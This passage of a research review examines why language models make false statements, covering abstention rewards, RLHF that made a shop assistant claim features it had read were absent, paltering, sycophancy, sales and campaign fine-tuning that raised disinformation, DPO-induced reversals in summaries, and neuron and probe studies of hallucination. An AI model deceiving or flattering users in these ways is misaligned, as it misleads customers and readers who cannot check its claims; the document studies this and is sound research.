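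Llama did worse after fine-tuning on the correct answers alone than with no further training. It got 75.2 percent of questions wrong and the other 24.8 percent right. Wei and colleagues think that training a model to give answers it hasn't already learned encourages it to make things up. This fine-tuning didn't reward guesses, but every example contained an answer.

Before any of this training, the model already had some ability to tell when to abstain, though a single response didn't show it reliably. Wei and colleagues sampled several responses to each question from this model and took the most common one. As they sampled more responses, the model made fewer errors, and both its accuracy and its abstention rate rose. After training with the binary reward, the model almost never abstained, however many responses they sampled. The objective therefore changed the rate of falsehoods partly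 by strengthening or suppressing the model's existing tendency to abstain on the right questions.

The size of the reward for abstaining also affects how often a model answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for *r*, giving thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. On one benchmark, where the model could also consult retrieved web pages, it abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of questions and got 26.9, 19.4 and 15.8 percent wrong, respectively. Both trends are in the direction the formula predicts.

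### When the reward for abstaining fails

A reward that works for one model can make another abstain on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward for two smaller models that answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, an IBM model with 2 billion weights, got 46.8 percent right before training. After training with *r* at −0.25, a threshold of 37.5 percent, it abstained on 7 percent of the questions. It abstained on 78 percent with *r* at 0, and on all of them with *r* at 0.3.

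The jump occurs because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores best by answering everything if its overall accuracy is above the threshold, and nothing if it is below. Granite comes close to this pattern, although it had some ability to choose, since about 71 percent of the few answers it gave with *r* at 0 were right. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, which has twice as many weights, started at 67.5 percent accuracy. With *r* at 0.3, it abstained on 41 percent of the questions and was right on about 82 percent of those it answered. The same reward made one model abstain on everything and the other answer selectively. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by as much as ten points, but the difference between the two models is much larger.

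Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen an answer that the model never tries. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" only 0.03 percent of the time before training, although the prompt told it to do so when uncertain. After training with *r* at −0.25, it never abstained. Its accuracy rose from about 46 percent to 66 percent, and its errors fell to 34 percent. To get it to abstain, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30 percent of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with *r* at −0.5, this version abstained on 39 percent of the problems, got 26 percent wrong and got only 35 percent right. With one point for each correct answer and a penalty of one point per error, it would score 9 points per hundred problems, compared with 32 for the version that never abstained.

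The grader can also cause problems, because rewards depend on its verdict, which may be wrong. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based grader, Llama abstained on about 96 percent of questions and got none right. A rule-based grader is likely to reject correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes answering less rewarding on average than abstaining.

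### Rewards for approval

Many assistants learn from graders who don't check answers against known facts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, and training makes the ones they like more probable. This works for qualities that people can judge by reading an answer, such as clarity. But when people can't check a claim, such as one about the inside of a phone, they may like a false answer as much as a true one.

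Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that trained it for immediate user satisfaction. They used the simulated shop from this report's earlier example of the 5G phone. The customer asks for a certain feature but sees only the prices. In the assistant's prompt, the cheapest product is listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or listed with no mention of it. The researchers made all three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios.

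| What the assistant's information says | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training achieved its aim, with more than 80 percent of responses now receiving the evaluator's top rating. But the assistant also recommended products in much the same way regardless of what it had read about them.

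The table contains two kinds of false statement. When the prompt leaves the feature out, the assistant is guessing, as with an unknown birthday. When the prompt says that the feature is absent, the assistant contradicts information it has just received. Liang and colleagues argue that the model became less committed to reporting the facts, rather than more confused about them. As evidence, they compared its claims with its answers to separate multiple-choice questions about the same products. After RLHF, it made many more positive claims about features that it gave a low probability of being present.

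Their Bullshit Index measures this change. It is one minus the strength of the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose an assistant gives four phones probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of supporting 5G. If it says the first two support 5G and the others don't, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says the third phone supports 5G too, the correlation falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35. In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), a large change on a scale from 0 to 1.

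The same incentive could produce sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy). If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training for high ratings rewards agreement even when the user is mistaken. Liang and colleagues classify sycophancy as a form of bullshit but didn't measure it separately. In their shop experiment, the assistant does something closely related when it tells customers that a product has the feature they hope for.

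RLHF also increased paltering, which is making statements that are literally true but misleading. For example, an investment adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. The estimated harm of paltering to the customer, measured by the quality of the resulting purchase, nearly doubled. A reward that penalised only false sentences would not penalise paltering.

The effect was smaller outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, paltering and unsupported claims each rose by 8 to 9 percent. In the shop, the model had an unusually strong reason to make false claims, since the customer wanted the cheapest product with the right feature.

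### Training for sales, votes and attention

Approval can also be a purchase or a vote. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models with 8 billion weights each write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winners. In a second variant, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons for their choices.

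Another language model checked the texts for false claims. The table gives the share of texts it flagged before training, then after each kind of training.

| Type of falsehood | Model | Before | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
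| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Falsehood increased in most cases even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, a death toll of at least 78 became 80.

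The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or about three more flagged posts per hundred. Llama's posts instead became more accurate as they became more popular. Training on winning sales pitches raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by more than half but barely improved its sales, which is hard to explain as a trade of truth for success. Some of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning a model on its own texts rather than from the audience's preferences. Fine-tuning another copy on a random selection of those texts would show how much.

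The results for campaign messages are more consistent, since both models won more votes and made more false claims. But the shop experiment provides much stronger evidence that rewards for approval cause falsehood, because the changes were far larger and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about each product.

### Preference pairs and altered summaries

The developers of some open models publish the weights after each stage of training, so other researchers can see when a behaviour appears. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used such weights to study how a model summarises a document that conflicts with what the model otherwise treats as true. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim. One version contained a claim that models treat as true, and the other contained a claim that conflicts with it. They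 counted a summary as faithful if it reported the document's claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

When a model summarizes a document, a statement is false if it misreports what the document says. A summary that turns "the study found the treatment harmful" into "the study found the treatment safe" misreports the study even if the treatment is safe. Because the document is in the prompt, the error doesn't come from missing knowledge, as an invented birthday does.

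The gap is the difference between the two rates of faithful summaries. For Tulu-3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, it was 4.2 percentage points after fine-tuning on example answers and 31.2 points after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the 8-billion-weight version, it rose from 6.3 to 26.1 points, and in OLMo-3 7B from 5.0 to 11.3. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, did not close the gap in any of these families.

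The kind of error also changed. On claims related to safety or social bias, Tulu-3 70B reversed the document's claim without saying so in 6.2 percent of summaries before DPO and 46.9 percent after it. It added cautious wording, such as "alleges" in place of "confirmed", in only 2.3 percent before and 4.9 percent after. A reader would have to check the original document to detect a reversed claim, whereas they would notice a hedge or a refusal in the summary itself.

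One possible explanation is that preference pairs taught the models to avoid repeating harmful claims, which the models then extended to summaries. Zahraei and colleagues tested this in two ways on models they trained themselves. First, they removed the safety examples from the training data. This made the model more faithful on safety-related documents but slightly less faithful on factual and mathematical ones, so the overall gap after DPO fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Second, they rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary of a disputed document was preferred, then repeated only the DPO stage, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

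The second test directly changes the training signal, as TruthRL does with its abstention reward. The effect is large, but half of the gap remained. In the study's own training runs, fine-tuning on examples had already produced 9.7 points of the gap before the model saw any preference pairs.

Zahraei and colleagues scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful summaries with the Tulu 3 reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. It favoured the faithful summary in 97.4 percent of pairs on matters of opinion, but in only 78.6 percent on safety-related documents. Since it still usually preferred faithful summaries of safety-related documents, it is unclear why training on such preferences would make a model reverse so many claims. Zahraei and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from the effect of the data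 it learns from. That would require training matched models with several algorithms on identical preferences.

### Small models and simulated judges

Critics can object that most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than commercial assistants, and relied on other language models to judge the results. A small model may be poor at predicting whether its answers are correct, and a language model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

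The objection about judges is weakest for TruthRL, where the judge only had to compare a short answer with a known correct one. Wei and colleagues repeated the grading on one benchmark with three judges, and the ternary version's error rate stayed between 18.2 and 20.2 percent. Judging whether a text is misleading is harder. In tests by Liang and colleagues with 1,500 people in total, participants agreed poorly about which statements were bullshit, although the language model matched the majority's verdict 70 to 90 percent of the time. This uncertainty affects their figures for paltering much more than the figures in the table above, for which the judge only had to decide whether the assistant had claimed a feature.

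El and Zou tested whether success with a simulated audience carries over to people. Participants compared pairs of product pitches by Llama and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent). This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive to real customers, but only for sales and only for one of the two models.

There is some evidence that the ternary abstention reward also works in larger models. On one benchmark, it reduced the error rate of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 27.1 to 18.2 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent under the same conditions. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average error rate over four benchmarks fell from 28.6 to 21.0 percent, and accuracy stayed at about 51 percent. The larger models made fewer errors to begin with, so there were fewer to correct. For these models, Wei and colleagues compare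 the ternary reward only with prompting, so their results don't show how much a binary reward would increase errors in a model with 70 billion weights.

In the summary experiment, larger models did worse. Llama-3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion weights and 26.1 points with 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model Anthropic released in February 2026, had the largest gap, at 32.3 points. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger beliefs and better detect when a document conflicts with them. But the gap counts every departure from a faithful summary, including refusals, so two models can have almost the same gap while one mostly refuses and the other mostly states falsehoods. On safety-related documents that conflicted with the model's beliefs, Claude Sonnet refused in 46.6 percent of cases and reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent, whereas Tulu-3 70B after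 DPO reversed it in 46.9 percent.

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF only on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and the shop experiment has no comparable test on larger ones. They tested larger and commercial models only with different prompts, which can't show how RLHF changed those models. The rise in false claims from 11.8 to 67.9 percent, measured when the assistant had read that a feature was absent, is therefore firmly established only for a small model trained to please customers who couldn't check its claims.

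## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing?

Wei and colleagues found that, even before they trained Llama to abstain, it could identify to some extent which questions to decline. Its network must therefore respond differently to questions it can answer and questions it can't. Researchers look for such differences in the activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer.

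Most of these numbers are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. They infer what a feature represents from the texts in which it is active. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs, which is called steering, and see how the output changes.

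### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked two open models from Google, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each feature then received a score:

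*s* = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

A feature that is active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. For features that respond to unknown names, the score is the rate for unknown names minus the rate for known ones. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers and worked for players, films, cities and songs. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

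Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but steering with them also changed how often the chat model declined to answer. They asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could produce this feature, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had only a slight effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. Pretraining had produced a signal of familiarity, which post-training seems to have linked to refusals.

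The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. To retrieve a fact about a person, later layers copy information from the last token of the name. They copy less from this token when the name is unfamiliar, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made them copy less even when the name was familiar.

These effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports a much stronger effect in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Steering towards unfamiliarity made the model refuse every question about well-known names, and steering towards familiarity made it answer every question about unknown and invented ones. Familiarity was also a matter of degree. Without steering, the model refused questions about seven well-known names, most of which were among the less familiar ones, as measured from its activations.

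A model may also answer even though its activations contain a sign that the answer could be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues compared the activations of the chat version of an earlier small Gemma model just before it gave right and wrong answers. They found a feature that is also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, this feature is more active before the wrong one 73 percent of the time.

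### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million features and computed how much each active feature raised or lowered the others on a single prompt. They then checked the resulting diagram by steering the original model.

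Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. The weights were the same both times, so the difference came from the context. The researchers explain that post-training teaches the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as the assistant.

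Their diagram suggests how this works. Features that respond to the chat format activate "can't answer" features whatever the user asks, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates the "can't answer" features more strongly. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress those "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

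Steering mostly confirmed this. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened these features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

### A familiar name with a missing fact

A model can recognise a name but lack the fact a user asks for. Haiku was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who helped run the study.

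When Haiku was asked about Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When it was asked about Karpathy, several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues then reversed the error by weakening the "known answer" features. The "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually Haiku declined to name a paper. The opposite intervention made it invent a paper by Batson.

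Once the model has started to answer, this paper is a likely continuation because Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is one of the best known on the subject. The same mechanism might explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, a published researcher whose name it may have recognised, although Lindsey and colleagues didn't study that model.

If familiarity switches off the refusal, it should be harder to train a model to decline questions about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It distinguishes false answers that draw on what the model associates with the subject, like the Karpathy paper, from those that don't. After training on 1,000 examples of declining questions where its false answer drew on no such association, a Llama model declined 82 percent of new questions of that kind. It declined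 only 28 percent of questions where its false answer did draw on an association, and training directly on questions of this second kind raised the figure to only 33 percent. The activations behind these answers varied too much between subjects for the model to learn a general rule.

The traced circuit is only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes. They often had to steer features at strengths far beyond their normal activity. Contrary to prediction, strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The work on the Gemma models partly makes up for these limitations because it covers many names and other networks.

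Researchers also disagree about what the default is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) concludes that certainty is the default and that a small group of features specific to uncertainty has to override it. This seems to contradict the result for Haiku, but Lindsey and colleagues explained why a reply begins with an apology, whereas this study explains how certain a model says it is. A chat model could decline by default and still express confidence by default once it has begun to answer. In both cases, a confident false answer appears when the features that signal ignorance are too weak.

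### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons rather than features. A neuron here is a small unit in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately. The researchers tested six open models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, to see whether a few neurons could predict that an answer is false.

The researchers began with trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and sampled ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever abstaining. This excludes lucky guesses and occasional slips. But it mixes false beliefs with guesses, because a question is kept whether the model gives the same wrong date ten times or ten different wrong dates.

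Next, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. For neuron *j* at token *t*, the measure is

CETT = ‖*h*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where *h* is the vector that the layer produces at that token, *h*ⱼ is the part of it that comes from neuron *j*, and the bars stand for length. If the whole vector has length 50 and the neuron's part has length 0.5, the neuron scores 0.01. The score ignores direction, so it doesn't indicate which words the neuron makes more likely. Gao and colleagues averaged it over the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris", and separately over all other tokens.

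They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from a weighted sum of these scores. The answer tokens of false responses were the positive examples. All other tokens, including the answer tokens of correct responses, were negative examples, so that the classifier wouldn't select neurons that respond to answers in general or to grammar. A penalty on the total size of the weights pushed nearly all of them to zero. The neurons left with a positive weight are the H-neurons ("H" for hallucination), which made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

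The table gives this classifier's accuracy on individual new responses, then the accuracy of a classifier that uses the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Half of the responses were false, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as the maker of a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

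| Model (H-neurons / random neurons, %) | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
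| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons beat random neurons in every setting, but their results include one exception. For Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, the H-neurons scored 43.1 percent, below both the random neurons and chance. The exception matters because questions about invented things are the clearest case of ignorance, since no model can know who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. In the other 23 comparisons, the H-neurons were better by 7 to 38 points. Random neurons also did better than chance in every case, and reached 80.9 percent for one model on invented things, so information about false answers is spread widely through the network.

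### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what H-neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They then measured how often the model went along with four kinds of prompt:

- questions with a false premise, for example about a cat's feathers
- questions that come with made-up information, for example about Marie Curie
- pushback, in which the user doubts the model's answer and asks if it is sure
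- harmful requests in wording designed to get around safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, or about 9 and 7 percentage points over the whole range if compliance is measured in percent. But some models became less compliant at intermediate factors on false premises and harmful requests, and Gemma-3-4B gave in to pushback more often at first and then less often as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong scaling pushes the activations outside their normal range.

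The H-neurons paper concludes that these neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user's request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents a birthday for much the same reason it abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

The test with made-up information is weak support for this, because a model that follows the document it has been given may be doing the task as intended. Compliance in that test means answering from the text in the prompt, which the benchmark scores as correct. Zahraei and colleagues likewise counted a summary as faithful when it reported a document's false claim.

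Inventions and harmful answers might also rise together for another reason. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of matched prompts to compare refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. Both kinds of refusal depend on a shared direction in the activations and become distinct mainly in the upper layers. If scaling H-neurons weakens this shared direction, the model will answer more questions of both kinds, even if no neuron encodes a tendency to please. This would less easily explain why the model gives in to pushback, since by then it has already answered.

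Gao and colleagues don't report scaling random neurons as a control, so their results alone don't rule out that any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Nguyen added this control in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, an informal replication on Gemma 3 4B. According to Nguyen's log, *Progress*, compliance was 64.2 percent with the H-neurons switched off and 70.5 percent with their activations tripled. When random neurons were scaled instead, it stayed near 66 percent. The effect is therefore probably real in this model, but it is small, and Nguyen also found flaws in the standard ways of measuring it.

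### Do these neurons cause false answers?

None of the four tests measures how often a model invents a fact it doesn't know. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) switched the neurons off in three models and also tripled their activations. In both cases, the share of wrong answers changed by less than one percentage point. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical questions, scaling the selected neurons changed the output barely more than scaling random ones did. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096.

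*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect. Switching off the "hallucination neurons" in Gemma 3 4B lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for random neurons. The grader counted abstentions as wrong, so accuracy could fall even if the model abstained more often and made fewer false statements. The drop therefore doesn't rule out that the neurons cause false answers, though we might otherwise expect accuracy to rise without them. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, switching off the neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but this is weak evidence of an effect because switching off random neurons raised it by 1.8 points.

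Cavus and colleagues also question whether these particular neurons are special. They selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and the activity of 19 of them correlated strongly (above 0.7) with that of a neuron outside the selection. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily, and a slightly different sample of questions can change which one it keeps. The figure of less than 0.1 percent is therefore the share of neurons the classifier needs, and many more may be involved.

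H-neurons work better as a means of detection. The classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia questions ranked false biomedical answers above correct ones 87 percent of the time. Vaddi and Vaddi report much worse transfer across six fields, with an average of 56 percent in a new field compared with 78 percent in the original one. However, their fields include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a wrong answer usually means that the model misjudged the text in the prompt rather than invented a fact. Both results are consistent with a signal that is common to factual questions but not to all kinds of error.

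H-neuron activity could indicate ignorance without causing the false answer. Gao and colleagues compared questions that the model always got right with questions that it always got wrong, and left out those where it abstained. In the remaining data, the model answered every question it didn't know, so the classifier couldn't separate not knowing from answering without knowing. That would require a third group of questions, where the model didn't know the answer and said so. If H-neurons were just as active on those questions, they would be a sign of ignorance rather than of a tendency to guess.

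There is stronger evidence that familiarity features cause guesses than that H-neurons do, because steering these features changes whether a model declines to answer or invents an answer, in some cases from one extreme to the other. Strong steering can create effects that don't occur in normal use, but even tripling the activations of H-neurons had little effect on factual errors.

### What pretraining leaves behind

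Gao and colleagues also asked when H-neurons arise. They applied the classifiers they had trained on the finished models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers ranked false answers above correct ones clearly more often than chance in all six models and on all three sets of questions. For the Mistral models on trivia questions, they did so more than 86 percent of the time.

They then measured how much post-training had changed each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). If post-training had changed H-neurons about as much as other neurons, their average rank would be about 0.5. It was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, but only somewhat above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

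This is good evidence that the signal exists before post-training. It fits less well with the over-compliance reading, since a base model has not been trained to satisfy users. A signal of missing knowledge would be just as useful for predicting text as for answering questions.

Gao and colleagues go further and trace the neurons to next-token prediction. They say this objective merely rewards fluent text, but it also penalises confident wrong guesses. By the end of pretraining, the objective, the data and the design of the network have all shaped the weights. The neurons could reflect how many facts appear only once in the data, or how imprecisely this kind of network stores facts. Finding the neurons in a base model doesn't show which of these causes produced them. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues doesn't predict the neurons either, because it makes no assumption about what is inside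 the model.

A neuron whose weights stay the same can still change roles, because post-training can change the parts of the network that use its output. The "unknown" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found already existed in the base model, where it marked unfamiliar names. In the chat model, it also triggers refusals. Post-training can therefore change how often a model guesses while leaving its internal signal that it doesn't know largely intact.

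## Does a model register internally that its statement is false?

The familiarity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Gemma models respond to a name, before the model has said anything about it. A network might also respond to whole statements, and differently to true and false ones. If it carries a signal that "The capital of France is Lyon" is false, and the model still makes that statement to a customer, ignorance can't be the whole explanation. But if the model invents a birthday because the network never learned the real date, the network has no basis for marking the wrong one as false.

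### Building a truth probe

To look for such a signal, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The H-neuron classifier learned from a model's own right and wrong answers, whereas a truth probe usually learns from ready-made sentences. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". They ran each one through models of the LLaMA-2 family and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They then averaged the activations for the true sentences (μ₊) and for the false ones (μ₋). The probe's direction is the difference,

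θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

and a new sentence with activations *x* scores θ·*x*. If the activations average zero, a positive score means "true".

We can see how this goes wrong in an invented network with only two activations. The first is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city mentioned in the sentence is in the country mentioned and −2 if it isn't, whatever the sentence claims.

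| Sentence | Truth | Activations | Score, probe trained on the first two | Score, probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | +10 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | +6 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −6 | +2 |

The first probe has the direction (2, 4). It sorts its training sentences perfectly but gets both negations wrong, because it relies mostly on association. Training on all four sentences gives the direction (2, 0), which ignores association.

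Real probes make the same mistake. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative sentences about cities. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. At layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences but scored about 0 on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers scored well on both.

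High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain something that correlates with truth in the sentences tested, but it could be another property, such as how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark checked this with the sentences about cities. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to a sentence correlated with its truth at 0.85 for affirmative sentences and −0.63 for negated ones, since "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. A probe that detected only probable text would therefore misclassify many of the negated sentences.

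Accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the signal. To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and had it label the statement TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to answer TRUE. The network evidently uses information stored there when asked to judge a statement, but the experiment doesn't test whether it uses the same information when choosing what to say.

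### Why predicting text might produce the signal

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that next-token prediction could lead a network to keep track of truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page calls the moon landing a hoax, a reader who recognises that claim as false can better predict that the page will also call the Earth flat.

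The paper looks for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1 percent of the events were labelled certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09 percent of cases, about twice the 0.044 percent expected by chance. But the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so it would apply even to a true report that nobody resigned, and the figures are only indirect evidence about false statements.

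The main argument comes from a toy world. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A network that has learned the facts can check the first attribute and use the result to predict the second. If there are very many attributes, a network that ignores this clue has an average loss on the second attribute that is higher by

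*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

This is 1 bit if half of the examples are true and about 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

Even that small gain was enough for a network to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. With ρ at 0.99, a single-layer network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 batches a linear probe could suddenly separate the two kinds of example. The network had learned to represent a subject and its correct attribute as roughly opposite vectors, so averaging "capital of France" with "Paris" nearly cancels them, while averaging it with "Rome" does not. A later step rescales every vector to a standard length, which magnifies what remains after a true pair and makes the next prediction more confident than it is after a false pair.

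When every training example was true, this network didn't develop the signal, although a simpler version with fixed attention did. Training on the error-free text in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues might therefore do little to teach a network the difference between true and false.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences about other people than after true ones. They then steered the model by adding 3(μ₊ − μ₋) to the activations at one layer. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

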